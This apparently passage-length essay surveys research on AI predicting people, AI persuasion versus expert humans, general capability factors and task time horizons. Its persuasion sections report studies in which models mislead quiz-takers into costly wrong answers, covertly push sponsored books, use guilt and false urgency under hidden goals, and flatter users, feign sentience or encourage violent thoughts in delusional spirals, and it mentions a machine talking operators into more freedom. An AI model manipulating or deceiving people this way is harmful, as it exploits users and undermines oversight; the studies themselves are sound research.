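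We can avoid this problem by asking the machine to predict what people will do. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used the pages people had "liked" on Facebook to predict their answers to a personality questionnaire. With about 70 likes, their computer model was more accurate than a friend, and with about 300 it was more accurate than a husband or wife. The model only had to recognise simple statistical patterns, so a machine can be better than people at such predictions without any deep understanding of the person.

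Later work gives some idea of the limit on how accurately anyone could predict a person's answers. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to an AI model, which then predicted how each person would answer survey questions. About 69% of its predictions matched the person's answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, only about 81% of their answers matched their earlier ones.

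The ceiling can be higher than 81%. Suppose a woman answers a yes-or-no question partly at random and says yes with probability q. Two of her answers agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²,

but someone who always predicts yes is right with probability q. If her answers agree 81% of the time, q is about 0.89. The best predictor would therefore be right about 89% of the time, which is more often than she agrees with herself. Many survey questions have more than two possible answers, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that the AI model had a good deal of room to improve.

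Predicting how someone's life will go is much harder. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported that 160 teams had tried to predict how children were doing at 15, including their school grades and whether their families had lost their homes. The teams had thousands of facts about each child's life up to age nine. Their best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model that used four facts. Today's AI might find patterns those teams missed, but no record of a child at nine will show that a parent's employer would close five years later.

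Probably no mind could predict a person completely. AI Impacts argues that the brain's activity can become unpredictable in less than a second, even to someone who knows its state as well as possible. But it also gives the example of the retina, whose nerve cells respond in a regular pattern to a light that flashes fewer than nine times a second and chaotically to one that flashes more than 15 times a second.

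Most practical uses of mind-reading don't need complete prediction. A buyer who knows that the seller will accept £300,000 doesn't need to know what he will think about next. In some contests, people can protect themselves from being predicted by acting at random, as a goalkeeper might by tossing a coin before a penalty. A seller who needs the money by Friday can't do this so easily.

A fair test would separate the machine's reasoning from its information. Researchers could give a machine and a person's closest friends the same records, ask them to predict choices the person had already made in private, and compare their scores with an estimate of the best possible score. If the machine did only slightly better than the friends and all of them were near that limit, the result would support the idea that evolution has left little room for improvement. If the machine was far ahead only when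 it had records the friends hadn't seen, its advantage would come mainly from access to data, which laws and companies can restrict.

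## Persuasion: AI beats expert humans, but why?

A machine that could work out what people think might use that knowledge to change their minds. Bostrom's book lists social manipulation among six abilities that could give a machine great power. A machine good at it could recruit human supporters or talk its operators into giving it more freedom. If it could persuade people to act and spend money for it, it wouldn't need hands or money of its own.

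In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They specify self-interest deliberately, because they doubt that earlier persuasion tests show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. In some of those tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. In another, they could give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway.

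### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 bonus

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with expert persuaders. The researchers ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, and registered their plans before collecting the data.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI that tried to increase their agreement, and rated the statement again. Half of these conversations lasted at least 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, instructed to argue from facts and evidence. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics, and the researchers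 measured each persuader's effect against that group.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Humans' effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 workers from an online survey site | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
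| Professional canvassers | 19 people with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Adding the last two columns gives the AI's own effect, about 13 points. The debaters had good reason to try hard, since they chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

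No individual did as well as the AI either. The best debater's estimated effect was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's in the same experiments. However, most persuaders held only about two dozen conversations or fewer, so the researchers adjusted each person's estimate towards the group average, which could have made an exceptionally persuasive person hard to spot.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the ratio is uncertain, but there is little doubt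 that Claude did better.

### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of closing the gap. First they coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only one point, which could be chance. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 is higher than the figure in the table because the AI did better in the first experiment than on average.) Go professionals improved by studying programs that beat them, but they had years to do it rather than eight hours.

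The other approach was to make the AI's replies shorter and slower. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The slower AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

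The slowdown also lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, and their ratings of how well it understood them by about seven. If the AI had been winning mainly by understanding people better, it should have kept more of its lead, because a persuader who knows what matters to someone can choose the right 50 words. Its advantage therefore seems to come more from how much it can say in a conversation than from a better understanding of the other person.

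This conclusion is tentative. The researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. The AI also had instructions to rely on facts, so the experiment doesn't show how persuasive it would be using other methods. Judging by the size of their improvement, the coached debaters made only about five checkable claims per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them, so the debaters were probably better at something other than supplying facts.

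Making more claims can also make up for not knowing what a listener cares about. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that more claims might work because one of them is more likely to appeal to that particular listener. Suppose a man would support a new railway only if it shortened his journey to work. A persuader who knows this can mention the shorter journey first, but one who doesn't can get the same result by listing dozens of benefits that include it.

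Writing faster than humans is a fair advantage for an AI, just as calculating faster is for a chess engine. But speed only helps persuasion up to a point, because people have to read the messages. At 294 words per reply, the AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, which takes around eight minutes to read. If it wrote three times as much, most people would probably stop reading.

### Changing minds and changing behaviour

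Facts may matter less when the aim is to get people to act. Several of the same researchers tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), where AI models tried to persuade nearly 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

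The second experiment compared eight strategies. The strategy that relied on facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the other strategies produced a gain of 23.7 points. The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most.

This leaves Claude's success with donations largely unexplained. Claude gave people concrete facts about what their money would do. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven kinds of influence the researchers asked about, from stirring emotions to helping people plan what to do, but those ratings may only reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. Nobody has tested whether a slower Claude would still raise more money than the canvassers.

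### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months for both Claude and the canvassers. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance.

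They also point out that the participants were paid volunteers talking by text to strangers. A friend or a family doctor may be more persuasive than any stranger, and some people are more convincing face to face. Experienced salespeople and negotiators might also have done better than the debaters. Outside a paid study, few people would spend 14 minutes discussing railway policy with a chatbot. But many people talk to chatbots every week, and repeated conversations might sustain an effect that would otherwise fade.

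The chat rules may have held the human persuaders back. They couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. Both rules made it harder to use AI secretly, but they also stopped debaters from sending prepared arguments in seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction explicitly allows people simple automated tools, and they make "the same prediction" for persuasion. If throughput is the AI's main advantage, letting people paste in prepared paragraphs might have removed much of it.

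### Has the prediction failed?

Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction has held up less well than the prediction itself. They thought human persuaders were close to the limit of persuasiveness, but AI changed opinions over 50% more than elite debaters did. They could fairly attribute this to speed, as they do with chess, but that would mean speed matters for more tasks than they expected.

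The prediction is about people acting against their own interests. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is a weak test of that, because the sum is tiny and many people are glad to give to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had rejected this kind of test a year earlier, when the sum was £20. The petitions are no better as a test, because the conversations mostly got people to sign if they already supported the cause.

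The quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. Participants earned money for correct answers to two-option questions. A partner, either a person or a language model, tried to talk them into the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human partners earned money whenever they succeeded.

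When the partner argued for the wrong answer, people followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45.7% of the time and human partners 35.4% of the time. People who worked alone got 70.2% of answers right, compared with 62.4% for those with a human partner trying to mislead them and 55.1% for those with Claude trying to mislead them. Claude was therefore better than the human partners at persuading people to choose wrong answers, even though those answers cost them money.

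But the quiz takers thought the answer was right, so they didn't know they were acting against their interests. Persuading someone to knowingly harm themselves is a different and probably harder task. The human partners were also ordinary survey workers, whereas the prediction concerns trained persuaders.

Claude's lead over the human partners also shrank as the quiz went on, starting at about 13 points and falling by roughly a point with each question. When people remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they became less willing to follow it later. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did well because it expressed more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this explanation in their own data and found that it did not account for the AI's lead.

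Shoppers had less chance to become suspicious in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). About 2,000 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. With a chatbot told to promote them, 61.2% did. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be chance. When the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but only about 15% reported any bias.

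It isn't clear that this harmed anyone. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. People who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the rest to keep their book when offered $1 instead. After the researchers explained the trick, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points. The study also had no human bookseller for comparison, and a good one might have sold just as many.

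On the evidence so far, AI is better than trained people at changing opinions in text conversations and at raising small donations. It is also better than untrained people at misleading others in ways that leave them worse off. Nobody has published a direct test of the prediction, and a full test would be unethical because researchers would have to try to talk people into seriously harming themselves. But they could repeat the quiz with professional persuaders and larger rewards.

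### Personal data, bigger models and dirty tricks

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that AI models became only slightly more persuasive when they knew more about the person. In their experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models, some models received the person's opinion and their reasons for it, and others also learned from details such as age and party. This added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, and no method added more than one point. If persuasion depends on reading people, the gain should have been much larger.

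Other researchers have found larger benefits from personalisation. In 2024 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than general ones. The studies may disagree partly because they define personalisation differently. None of them tested a model that had years of someone's private messages, so they provide little evidence about an AI that knew a person really well.

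The 2025 experiments also tested whether larger models persuade better. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. If that trend continued, a gain of ten points would take about two million times as much computing power. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Among models that companies had trained for public use, size had no reliable effect on persuasion.

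Greater persuasiveness often came with less accuracy. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use as much information as possible, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims were probably a side effect and not the reason for its success, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one without that instruction.

Manipulative tactics don't reliably help either. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, America and India in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They gave copies of the model a hidden goal and told some of them to pursue it with tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the policy conversations, the copies told to use manipulative tactics did so in 30.3% of their replies, and the others did so in 8.8%. Yet the two versions usually had similar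 effects, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success.

The results also varied by subject. Compared with written information cards, Gemini had a strong influence on how people divided an imaginary investment, but much less on which food supplement they preferred, perhaps partly because the supplement cards were unusually persuasive. The limits of AI persuasion therefore seem to depend on the subject. An AI that is good at talking people into a risky investment may be much worse at changing what they do about their health.

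### Months with a chatbot

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but some people talk to the same chatbot for months. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2,000 British adults who talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal.

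People initially found the warm versions more engaging by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the lead had fallen to four points by the twentieth conversation. People nevertheless became more attached to the warm versions and felt sadder when conversations ended, and their wellbeing didn't improve. Moderately warm versions were more popular than the warmest ones. Letting the AI remember earlier conversations didn't make it more appealing.

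Some chatbot users have come to serious harm. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. All 19 showed signs of delusions, and one died by suicide. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained flattery or similar behaviour, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users mentioned violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

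These people acted against their own interests far more than anyone who gave away a few pence. But the researchers studied only people who had already come to harm, so we can't tell from the logs how common such cases are. We also can't tell how much of the harm the chatbots caused, because some users might have developed delusions anyway. According to *DelusionEval* (2026), a growing clinical literature suggests that feedback loops between user and chatbot drive some of the harm. If so, a chatbot can do damage without being a skilled persuader. A friend who agrees with everything a troubled person believes can also make matters worse, but a chatbot is available at any hour.

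### The dispute over "superpersuasion"

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Writers often call this "superpersuasion", but they don't agree on what counts. In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) used the word as a heading for the experiments with debaters and canvassers and called the results "definitive". Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose model did best in those experiments. Others use the word for something much stronger, such as being able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. A lead of five or six points over experts is superpersuasion in Clark's sense but falls far short of this stronger one.

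Sceptics doubt that the stronger kind is possible. They argue that if persuasion had a very high ceiling, a few people would be able to win over any audience, just as a few people dominate chess. Yet even famous politicians usually succeed in only one time and place, and salespeople owe much of their success to finding the right customers and making many attempts. People also resist when they notice someone trying to manipulate them. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication that propose hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded.

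The absence of such people is weaker evidence than it seems. Before 2016, nobody had seen a Go player as strong as AlphaGo. The gap between human groups in the persuasion experiments was also a poor guide to what AI could do, since random laypeople and elite debaters were less than four points apart and the AI was ahead of both.

A more practical doubt is whether AI can get enough practice at persuasion. The post *slightly super persuasion will do* guesses that superhuman ability in mathematics will arrive long before superhuman persuasion, because it may take much longer to learn whether an attempt at persuasion succeeded. The post also expresses doubt about this guess, since models were already fairly persuasive. AI went on to beat the elite debaters around November 2025, about six months before a language model first solved a somewhat famous research problem in mathematics.

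Feedback on a short conversation is quick, because a researcher can ask for the person's opinion as soon as it ends. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers used about 56,000 conversations to train a program that predicted which of several possible replies would be most persuasive. This program raised a small open model's effect from about six points to nine, similar to that of the much larger GPT-4o. The same method added less than a point to the leading models' effect. Finding out what changes someone's behaviour for years would take far longer, and a developer would need many people willing to take part.

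The post *my brush with superhuman persuasion* argues that bribery and blackmail are the most effective ways to persuade someone, and that AI will become vastly superhuman at persuasion because it can discover everyone's secrets, fears and desires. Such an AI would need access to the secrets, money for the bribes and a believable way to carry out the threats. Those are resources rather than skill, and banks, courts and privacy laws can limit them. But an AI that knew which of a thousand officials was deeply in debt would need much less money than one that had to guess.

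Even modest persuasive ability could matter if an AI used it on enough people. The professional canvassers had each held about 10,000 conversations over their careers, and one AI model can hold that many at the same time. A campaign that switched from canvassers to AI might gain a few points per conversation, but it could gain far more by talking to a thousand times as many voters, if it could get them to reply.

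## Current models across many kinds of work: one general ability or an uneven profile?

Claude Opus 4.6 raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, and it can also write software and review contracts. Researchers can therefore compare how well one model does many kinds of work, and check whether newer models get better at all of these together.

### Finding a general factor

Psychologists have looked for a general factor in people's test scores since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability partly explained how well schoolchildren did in different subjects. Researchers can look for one in AI by analyzing models' scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI) in the same way.

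Researchers start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, called the first principal component. If it has positive weights on all the benchmarks and accounts for much of the variation, it is a general factor. The second component is the weighted sum that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

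Suppose there are n tests and every pair has the same correlation, r. The first component then accounts for a share of the variation equal to

(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

With ten unrelated tests, that is only 10%. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, it is 55%.

Models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. The research group Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. A model that does well at coding, for example, usually does well at science questions. In a larger set of benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for about half the variation in scores, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

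The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, but bad at understanding images and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

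The *ADELE technical blog* mentions two studies from 2023: one found a single general factor in language models, and the other found three. It adds that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and that nobody has done the same for AI.

### One factor, very different gains

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model a single capability number, C. They gave each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, for how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

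1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Under the formula, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average.

OpenAI's GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. The table shows the formula's results for both models on four imaginary benchmarks.

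| Benchmark | D | α | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 3 | 99.2% | 99.96% |
| Medium | 2.1 | 3 | 18% | 84% |
| Very hard | 4 | 3 | 0.07% | 1.7% |
| Medium, but capability matters little | 2.1 | 0.3 | 46% | 54% |

One number explains every score in the table exactly, but the gain is 66 percentage points on one benchmark and less than one on another. Predicting coin tosses would be an extreme case, because every model would score 50% and the slope would be zero. So a strong general factor is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that many tasks leave little room for improvement.

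A general factor also reflects only how models compare with one another. Suppose every model beat chemistry professors at chemistry and lost to children at picture puzzles. If the models that were better at chemistry were also better at the puzzles, there would be a strong general factor, but every model would still have a very uneven profile compared with a person.

### Is there one ability behind the factor?

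Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the pattern. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and models improve at all of them because customers want them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence.

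The economist Robin Hanson parodied the deep view in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011). He imagined someone who discovers a general theory of "betterness" and uses it to improve his health, his wealth and the theory itself. After a few rounds, he is so much better at everything that he could conquer the world. Hanson thinks there is probably no such theory, because "betterness" is just a word for whatever we want more of. He suspects that "intelligence" is likewise a word for doing well at many mental tasks. He compares minds to cities, whose many interdependent parts usually have to improve gradually.

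AI developers have since found that they can improve many skills at once, without any grand theory, by using more computing power. Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes. On average, ten times as much computing power raised capability by about 0.39, more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Meta did not need separate work on each skill to get from the small models to the large ones, which supports the deep view. But a larger training run may just teach a model more about thousands of separate subjects. This is also not the explosion Hanson was mocking, since each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last.

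### "Strange" intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), reject a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Reducing this to one number requires deciding how much each goal and environment counts, and they argue that any such decision is arbitrary.

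For example, suppose Ana scores 90 at mathematics and 30 at reading faces, while Ben scores 50 and 60. Ana has the higher average, 60 to 55, if both skills count equally, but Ben has the higher average, about 57 to 50, if reading faces counts double.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI's "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. An image program that recognises thousands of objects may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone changes the picture in ways no person would notice. They don't think this mistake shows that the program is stupid, any more than optical illusions show that people are. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI is good at anything else.

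They expect AI to stay uneven, and think a system with a mixture of superhuman strengths and weaknesses is much likelier than one that outperforms people at virtually everything. This prediction depends on the claim that a mind built differently from ours will keep some weaknesses. Aeroplanes support both sides of this, since they are built very differently from pigeons and fly far faster and higher, but can't land on a twig. The prediction doesn't follow from the problem of weighting. Someone who scored 95 at mathematics and 70 at reading faces would beat both Ana and Ben whatever the weights, so a superintelligence could be ahead of everyone even if intelligence has no single scale.

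### Paid projects

Most benchmarks consist of questions or short tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on whole jobs, using 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on freelance websites, in fields including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same instructions and files the professional did, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

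In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, even though models already did very well on tests of knowledge and reasoning. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Part of the rise from 2.5% to 16.1% came from the software around the model. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the new set-up included a second agent that acted as a demanding client and sent faulty work back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

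The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% could come from a smaller improvement in each part of the work rather than a sudden leap in ability. If every project had 20 steps and one failure ruined the result, an agent that succeeded at 83% of steps would complete about 2.4% of projects, and one that succeeded at 91% would complete about 15%.

Fable 5 still failed on more than 80% of the projects, and high scores on other tests don't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

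The Remote Labor Index can't show how much better AI is than people where it outperforms them, because a project counts as one success whether the AI's work is slightly better than the professional's or ten times better. The index also doesn't account for how quickly the agent finished.

### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares fields by a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involved looking at a screen and operating a computer. METR (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

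Time horizons in software have since grown much longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were rapidly getting better at skills used in AI research and that this improvement was getting harder to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that horizons across all economically valuable work will differ by several orders of magnitude. It also notes that the human task times it uses are closer to what a new employee or outside contractor would need than to what someone who already knows the job would need.

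Horizons may differ greatly even within one field. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmarks imply horizons 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He attributes the difference to the messiness of real work and to benchmark designers' preference for tasks a computer can mark.

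His figures depend on converting one capability index into time horizons, and he acknowledges the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If a quarter of the requests were impossible, even a perfect worker would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. Still, only a very large error would remove a gap of more than thirtyfold.

For some kinds of work, how long a task takes people doesn't indicate how hard it is for AI. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold on the Remote Labor Index. For example, making a quick logo may be harder for a model than doing a week of data analysis.

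### Quick and clear answers

Mukunda extends his point about rapid feedback in mathematics to AI's uneven abilities elsewhere. His example is the race to build the first aeroplane. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his design worked only as a small model, and the full-sized plane fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights tested up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and built a plane the pilot could constantly correct. Mukunda argues that AI succeeds first where it gets this kind of correction, as in coding and finance, and that extra intelligence is worth less in the work that remains.

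How quickly results arrive matters so much for AI because models learn from them during training. If a program takes a minute to test, a thousand computers can run a million tests in about 17 hours, and the model can learn from all of them. A thousand hospitals can try a thousand cancer treatments at once, but if the results take five years to appear, nobody can use them to design the next treatments until then.

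METR's latest tests fit this explanation, because models did poorly on two tasks whose answers no computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models tried to design new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

But feedback can't be the whole explanation. Clicking the right button gives an immediate and clear result, yet models were far behind at operating computers in 2025. METR mentions poor perception as one cause, and in one test, 75% of the failures examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks.

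Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, objects that people who argue as Mukunda does confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. He estimates that AI is only about two years behind on tasks that are hard to check. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. On a test of philosophical and other conceptual arguments, models would match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued. Todd argues that the usual training methods still work but take longer when answers are hard to check, and that models carry over some of what they learn from easier cases.

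Todd's evidence from book sales is weaker. He says books with substantial AI-generated text now earn about 10% of book revenue, but sales can grow because such books are cheap to produce, even if they aren't very good. He also accepts that creative writing, conceptual reasoning and choosing good research questions may be improving more slowly than other skills.

### When thinking is only part of the work

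A project can also need things that thought can't supply. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence". In economics, a marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of an input. A second driver adds a lot to a delivery firm with two vans, but a third adds little until the firm buys another van. Likewise, extra intelligence adds little to a project that mainly lacks data, equipment or time.

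Drug trials are a standard example. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of thinking and eight of laboratory work, finding patients and waiting to see whether they recover. Infinitely fast thinking would still leave those eight years, so by Amdahl's law the whole project would be only 10/8, or 1.25, times as fast. Thinking ten times as fast would already cut the total to 8.2 years, which is nearly all of the possible reduction.

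Mukunda gives the Manhattan Project as an example. The Los Alamos laboratory had some of the best physicists in the world but accounted for only 4% of the project's cost. About 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

However, better thinking can also shorten or redesign the other 80%. A cleverer researcher might skip a useless experiment or find a way to run two tests at once. If she cut the other eight years to four, and thinking took no time, the project would be 2.5 times as fast. After the war, for example, engineers developed centrifuges that enrich uranium with a small fraction of the electricity the wartime diffusion plant needed.

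Amodei makes a similar argument about drug trials, which he thinks are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Detecting a small effect takes many patients. If half of patients recover without a drug and 55% recover with it, a trial needs about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If 80% recover with the drug, about 36 in each group is enough. So a machine that designed much better drugs would also make trials smaller and cheaper.

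A smaller trial isn't always faster, though. If doctors want to know how many patients survive for five years, they have to wait five years whether the trial has 36 patients or 1,560. The first Covid vaccines got through their trials in under a year partly because they worked so well, but also because governments paid for factories in advance and the virus was common enough for volunteers to catch it quickly.

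Amodei predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Even if thinking took no time, a tenfold gain in the example would require redesigning the other eight years of work to take only one. Nobody has shown that this is possible across most of biology.

Mazeika and colleagues left projects that required physical labour, contact with other people or a long wait for results out of the Remote Labor Index, so the agents' failures on it came mainly from their own weaknesses. On the excluded kinds of work, even an agent without those weaknesses would sometimes have to wait.

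### Is the gap closing?

Whether AI is becoming less uneven depends partly on how we measure the gap. Suppose a model's horizon is 100 minutes in software and two minutes at operating a computer, and both double every four months, roughly as METR found in 2025. A year later, the horizons are 800 minutes and 16 minutes. The difference has grown from 98 minutes to 784, but the software horizon is still 50 times as long, and the computer-use horizon is nearly two years behind it, as before.

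Driving was falling further behind software work. METR found that Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double the distance it could cover between failures. If the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 32-fold in 20 months.

Percentage scores can make the gap between a model's strengths and weaknesses appear to narrow. A model that already scores 99% on an easy test can gain only one more point, so its scores on harder tests appear to catch up as they improve. This explains some of the apparent narrowing between the Remote Labor Index and older benchmarks. The post *On Jaggedness* (May 2026) argues that the gap between AI's best and worst performance was still growing, because its best work kept improving while every model still made basic mistakes at something.

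One weak skill can hide a lot of progress in an AI's other skills. Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A person who does each step correctly 90% of the time completes 35% of jobs. An AI that does nine steps correctly 99% of the time but the tenth only 30% of the time completes 27%. If the AI improved to 90% on that step, it would complete 82%. So by the time AI matches humans at its worst skill, it may be far better than them at the whole job.

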